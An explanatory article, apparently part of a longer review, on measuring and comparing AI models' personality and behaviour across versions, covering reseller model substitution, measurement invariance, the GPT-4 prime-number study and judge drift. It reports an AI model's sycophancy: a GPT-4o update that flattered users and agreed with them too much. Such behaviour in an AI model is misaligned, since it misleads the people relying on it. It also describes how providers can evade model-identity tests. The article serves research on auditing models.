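Some services may never have provided the advertised model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own API and about 37% of the time through the resellers. They stress that a gap in performance isn't enough to identify its cause. Still, a psychologist who bought access from one of these services could publish personality results for the wrong model.

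Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable way to detect a change. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family or developer but not their size or precision, and that even their answers about family became unreliable when a system prompt identified them as Llama. They also studied providers who try to avoid detection. If a provider sent only 20% of requests to an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, model equality testing did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

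Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using hardware to verify which model is running. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and issue a signed statement of which software and weights are inside. In their trial with Llama 3 8B, this reduced the total output of a busy server by less than 3%, although a single user's request ran about 15% slower. The tester then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to take part. If the statement included a hash of the weights, a short code that changes whenever they do, a tester could confirm without seeing the weights that two questionnaires had gone to the same model.

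## Can scores from before and after an update be compared?

Suppose a tester repeats a questionnaire after a provider announces an update or a monitoring test indicates a possible change, and the model's agreeableness score has risen from 4.2 to 4.6. The model may have become more agreeable, or the update may only have changed how it answers questionnaires.

The two scores are comparable only if the test relates to the trait in the same way in both versions. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for tests designed specifically for AI, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993. In slightly simplified notation, it is

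$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

Here F is the distribution of the answers X, θ is the trait level, and g is the group, in this case the model version. If the trait level is known, knowing the version as well should not help predict the answers.

Psychologists usually check for invariance by fitting a factor model to each group's answers:

$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j\theta + \varepsilon_j$$

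Here λ_j is still the loading of item j, and the intercept ν_j is the item's baseline. Sühr and colleagues describe increasingly strict checks, which require equal loadings, then also equal intercepts, and then also equal error variances. Comparing average scores requires equal loadings and intercepts. If an update raises the intercepts, the answers go up even if the trait hasn't changed.

These checks need many respondents in each group, and a model version is only one respondent. Sühr and colleagues had models play many characters but could not run the checks, because the factor models used for humans fitted the answers too poorly. Even a successful check with characters would only show that two versions play characters in the same way.

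*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that between 0 and 23 items worked differently in pairs of models playing described people, depending on the models and the descriptions. Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.5 Plus never differed on more than five items, while gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash differed on at least 18. These models come from different developers. Successive versions of one model may be more alike, but a tester can't assume that.

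### One update, three answers

A tester who has kept the raw answers can check whether response bias changed, which is one common failure of invariance. In this invented example, the agreeableness scale runs from 1 to 5, and the last two rows use the formulas for trait and bias given earlier.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw answer, forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
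| Average raw answer, reverse-keyed items | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Score from recoded reverse-keyed items | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Trait estimate | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Response bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

The update only made the model choose higher numbers, which raised its agreeableness score on the forward-keyed items and lowered it on the reverse-keyed items. Comparing the two sets shows this, whereas either set alone would suggest that the model's agreeableness had changed.

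The formulas can't detect every failure. For example, if an update made the model describe itself more flatteringly, they would still show a rise in the trait. An update can also change the answer to a single item. If the developer trains the model to deny having feelings, its answer to "Feel others' emotions" might drop from 4 to 1. On a ten-item scale, that change alone would lower the agreeableness score by 0.3.

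Testers should therefore compare the items as well as the averages. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli adapted the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved:

$$RCI = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

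Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores before and after, and S_diff is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points, but it reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7%. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, which made the criterion too lenient for those of middling difficulty. A question that both versions answered correctly half the time would have had about an even chance of counting as changed. But most of the changes were far too large for this to explain; the median change was nine answers out of ten. The models had only 7 to 8 billion weights and the questions tested knowledge, so it is unclear whether answers to personality items would change as much.

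### The prime-number test

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made a well-known but misleading before-and-after comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the first version of the study, accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

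All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The reanalysis *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". The apparent collapse in ability was mostly a change in the default answer. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items has the same weakness, because a model that agrees with every item gets a high score whether or not it has the trait.

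The changed default doesn't fully explain the drop. When Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Given the earlier figure for primes, the 84.0% implies that the March snapshot recognised about 70% of the composites. The two analyses probably disagree because they used different composites. The reanalysis used only products of two primes above 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

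The prompt also told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March snapshot followed this instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June snapshot did not and wrote about four characters. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the drop came from this difference in following it. A personality questionnaire that asks for an explanation before each rating could have the same problem, because two versions given identical wording may not both write the explanation.

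GPT-4 also became less willing to answer opinion surveys between March and June. If a model starts refusing some items after an update, its average scores before and after are based on different sets of items.

### What comparisons between versions have found

*Feedback Forensics* compares what models write instead of giving them questionnaires. The researchers sent 500 prompts from real users to successive ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, and paired each reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. For each of 40 traits, such as friendliness or use of bold text, Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which reply showed the trait more, or whether neither stood out.

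The resulting score, called strength, multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which the judge picked one reply. Chance agreement is fixed at one half, so this simplifies to

$$\text{strength} = \frac{w - l}{n}$$

where w is the number of pairs in which the judge picked the new model's reply, l is the number in which it picked GPT-4o's, and n is the total. If the judge finds the new model friendlier in 150 pairs, GPT-4o friendlier in 50 and no difference in 300, the strength is 100/500 = 0.20. Because every model has the same reference, the scores of different versions can be compared, provided that the judge stays the same. Strength shows how often replies differ, but not by how much.

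For each trait, the researchers took the largest difference between any two models in a family. Over the 40 traits, these differences averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. Part of this gap comes from counting similar traits separately. Four of ChatGPT's largest shifts were in verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting, and bold and italics. GPT-5-Chat was wordier than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.23), while GPT-5.1-Chat was far less wordy (−0.85). Without those four traits, the averages are about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.10 for Claude. ChatGPT's style still changed the most, even though its three models came out closer together than those of the other families.

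The choice of judge made some difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the Gemini replies, the two judges reached the same conclusion for 68% of the trait scores. Most disagreements were about whether a difference was statistically significant, and the judges found significant differences in opposite directions in only 2.5% of cases.

Studies that gave questionnaires to successive versions are harder to interpret. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran a Big Five test 100 times on each model. GPT-3.5 scored very high on openness (85.9%) and agreeableness (84.6%). GPT-4's traits were generally less pronounced, but its neuroticism was notably higher. Choosing more neutral answers could produce this pattern by lowering high scores and raising low ones. That would change the loadings, and the formulas for trait and bias can't detect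 such a change.

Some of the same researchers later extended the comparison to GPT-5.2 in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026). Across 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the newer models appeared less left-leaning but kept what the paper calls progressive personality profiles. The researchers recommend using dated model versions, several questionnaires and a statistical test for drift. Dated versions identify the models being compared, but they don't ensure that a questionnaire works the same way in each.

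Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, looked for a trend across the whole field. They collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2019 and 2024, rescaled each trait to run from 0 to 1, and combined the traits into a measure of social desirability:

$$SDB = \frac{(O + C + A) - (N + E) + 2}{5}$$

The letters stand for the five traits. The measure rose by 0.047 a year, which was highly significant. Cadei and Internò suggest that models are learning to please people, partly because their training data contain more and more text from earlier chatbots.

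The regression doesn't separate a change in the models from a change in the tests. None of the scores for the seven models released before 2023 came from TRAIT, the scenario-based test, but 15 of the 24 scores for later models did. Putting two tests on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them equivalent, and Cadei and Internò acknowledge that giving every model the same test would be more robust. The measure also counts extraversion as undesirable, although GPT-4 claimed to be more extraverted when it could recognise the questionnaire.

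The pattern is different on a single test, the BFI, where conscientiousness rose from 3.19 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 4.15 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The six later models with BFI scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.56, with no clear upward trend. These scores are more consistent with a one-time rise as developers began training models to follow instructions than with a steady drift towards flattery, but ten models from two sources are too few to settle the matter.

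### Would a questionnaire have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. *Feedback Forensics* cites the episode as evidence that developers need better ways to measure personality. A useful before-and-after test should detect a change this obvious.

A Big Five questionnaire would probably have been a poor way to detect an increase in sycophancy, because its items contain no user's opinion for the model to agree with. Lin distinguishes sycophancy from a general tendency to agree with statements, and an update could strengthen sycophancy without affecting that tendency. If it strengthened both, the measured response bias would rise, but a tester interested only in the trait estimate would discard that measurement. Testers should therefore report both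 the trait estimate and the response bias.

Big Five scores also barely correlated with sycophancy in the June 2026 study of self-reports. Reading ordinary replies would have been better for detecting flattery. *Feedback Forensics* scored models on complimenting the user's question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.55 while its successor got −0.03. But every Gemini model scored only 0.01 or 0.02 on agreeing with a user who is wrong. Ordinary prompts give a model few chances to do this because they seldom contain a false belief.

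A more direct test is to give each version the moral-dilemma task described earlier and count how often it gives in to the user. If the update raised that rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 dilemmas per version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. However, the tester has to think of sycophancy beforehand, and the next unwanted change may be something else. *Feedback Forensics* also mentions OpenAI models that kept bringing up goblins, a habit that no standard questionnaire covers.

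### Testing both versions side by side

The safest comparison tests the old and new snapshots on the same days, in random order, before the provider retires the old one. Any fault in the tester's software then affects both versions equally. Lin warns that researchers who collect data before and after a treatment may mistake the effect of a hidden update in between for the effect of the treatment.

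Both versions may be available for only a short time. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Users of a chat app often can't choose an old version, so a tester who studies the app needs to collect a baseline before the update.

Both versions of the model should get the same system prompt, settings and items, and the items should have balanced keying. The tester should keep a core of these items in every later round, even when adding new ones. Some of the core items should be unpublished, because the updated model may have seen published ones in training.

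Using the same wordings for both versions also reduces error. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.30 across wordings, and the two versions' scores correlate at r = 0.80 because a wording that raises one tends to raise the other. Over w wordings, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = 0.30\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1 - r)}{w}}$$

With ten shared wordings, the standard error is 0.06, and the tester can treat a change of more than about 0.12 as real. If the tester chose ten different wordings for each version, r would be zero, the standard error would be 0.13, and the change would have to exceed 0.26 to count as real.

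An open-weight model running on the tester's own computers can serve as a control. Its weights, software and settings stay fixed, so any lasting change in its average score must come from the test procedure. The tester subtracts that change:

$$\Delta = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here S is the service's score and C is the control's score. If the service's warmth rating rises from 6.0 to 6.6 and the control's rises from 5.1 to 5.5, the corrected rise is only 0.2. This correction matters most when the tester can't run the two versions at the same time. It assumes that the change in procedure affects both models equally, and it can't correct for changes the provider makes, such as a new system prompt. Cacioli ran both the old and the new models on one computer with fixed random seeds, which removes these uncertainties but requires downloadable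 weights.

### Keeping the judge fixed

If a language model rates the replies, an update to that judge can look like a change in the model under test. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer judges. The newer judge was significantly stricter or more lenient in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have seen scores fall by 133 points with no change in the quality of the students' writing.

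A judge's correlation with human scores would not reveal this problem, because correlations ignore a constant shift. All 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and Sunkavalli could remove almost all of the false 133-point decline by calibrating the judges against human scores. Personality ratings may behave differently from essay marks, but a tester can run the same check by rescoring a fixed set of chatbot replies.

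Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, which was serving as a judge, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this risk. If a hosted judge becomes unavailable, the tester can have a new one score the stored replies from both versions of the chatbot, but must not combine the old judge's ratings of one version with the new judge's ratings of the other.

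### When the old version is gone

Stored replies make it possible to compare versions of a model after one is no longer accessible, even on traits nobody had in mind when the replies were collected. *Feedback Forensics* did this for the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, using replies that Chatbot Arena had published. The researchers sent the same prompts to the public version and had a judge compare the pairs. The experimental version was wordier (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95).

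The archive should include every raw answer, because the five trait scores alone don't allow a tester to correct a scoring mistake, separate trait from bias or leave out an item that turns out to be faulty. It should also include the exact prompts, dates, settings and refusals, and log probabilities if the service returned them.

Saved answers from an old version cover only the questions it was asked at the time. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't find out afterwards what a model would have said last week or last year. If the original questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, nobody can now add reverse-keyed ones to estimate the old version's bias. Nor can anyone check whether a different wording would have changed the score if only one was used. If a new kind of behaviour causes concern, there may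 be no earlier data to compare it with.

A control model can partly solve this problem. Suppose a tester gave questionnaire A to the old version and to an open-weight control, and now wants to use a better questionnaire, B. The tester can give B to the control, compare its scores on A and B, and use the difference to convert the old version's score. But this assumes that the two questionnaires relate to each other in the same way in both models, which is another form of the invariance already in doubt.

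Metaxa and Engler recommend asking a broad set of questions at regular intervals and storing the answers, before anyone knows which questions will matter. Their system sends queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, but the rise was gone a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't say what caused it. A tester who compared only August with October would have seen no change.
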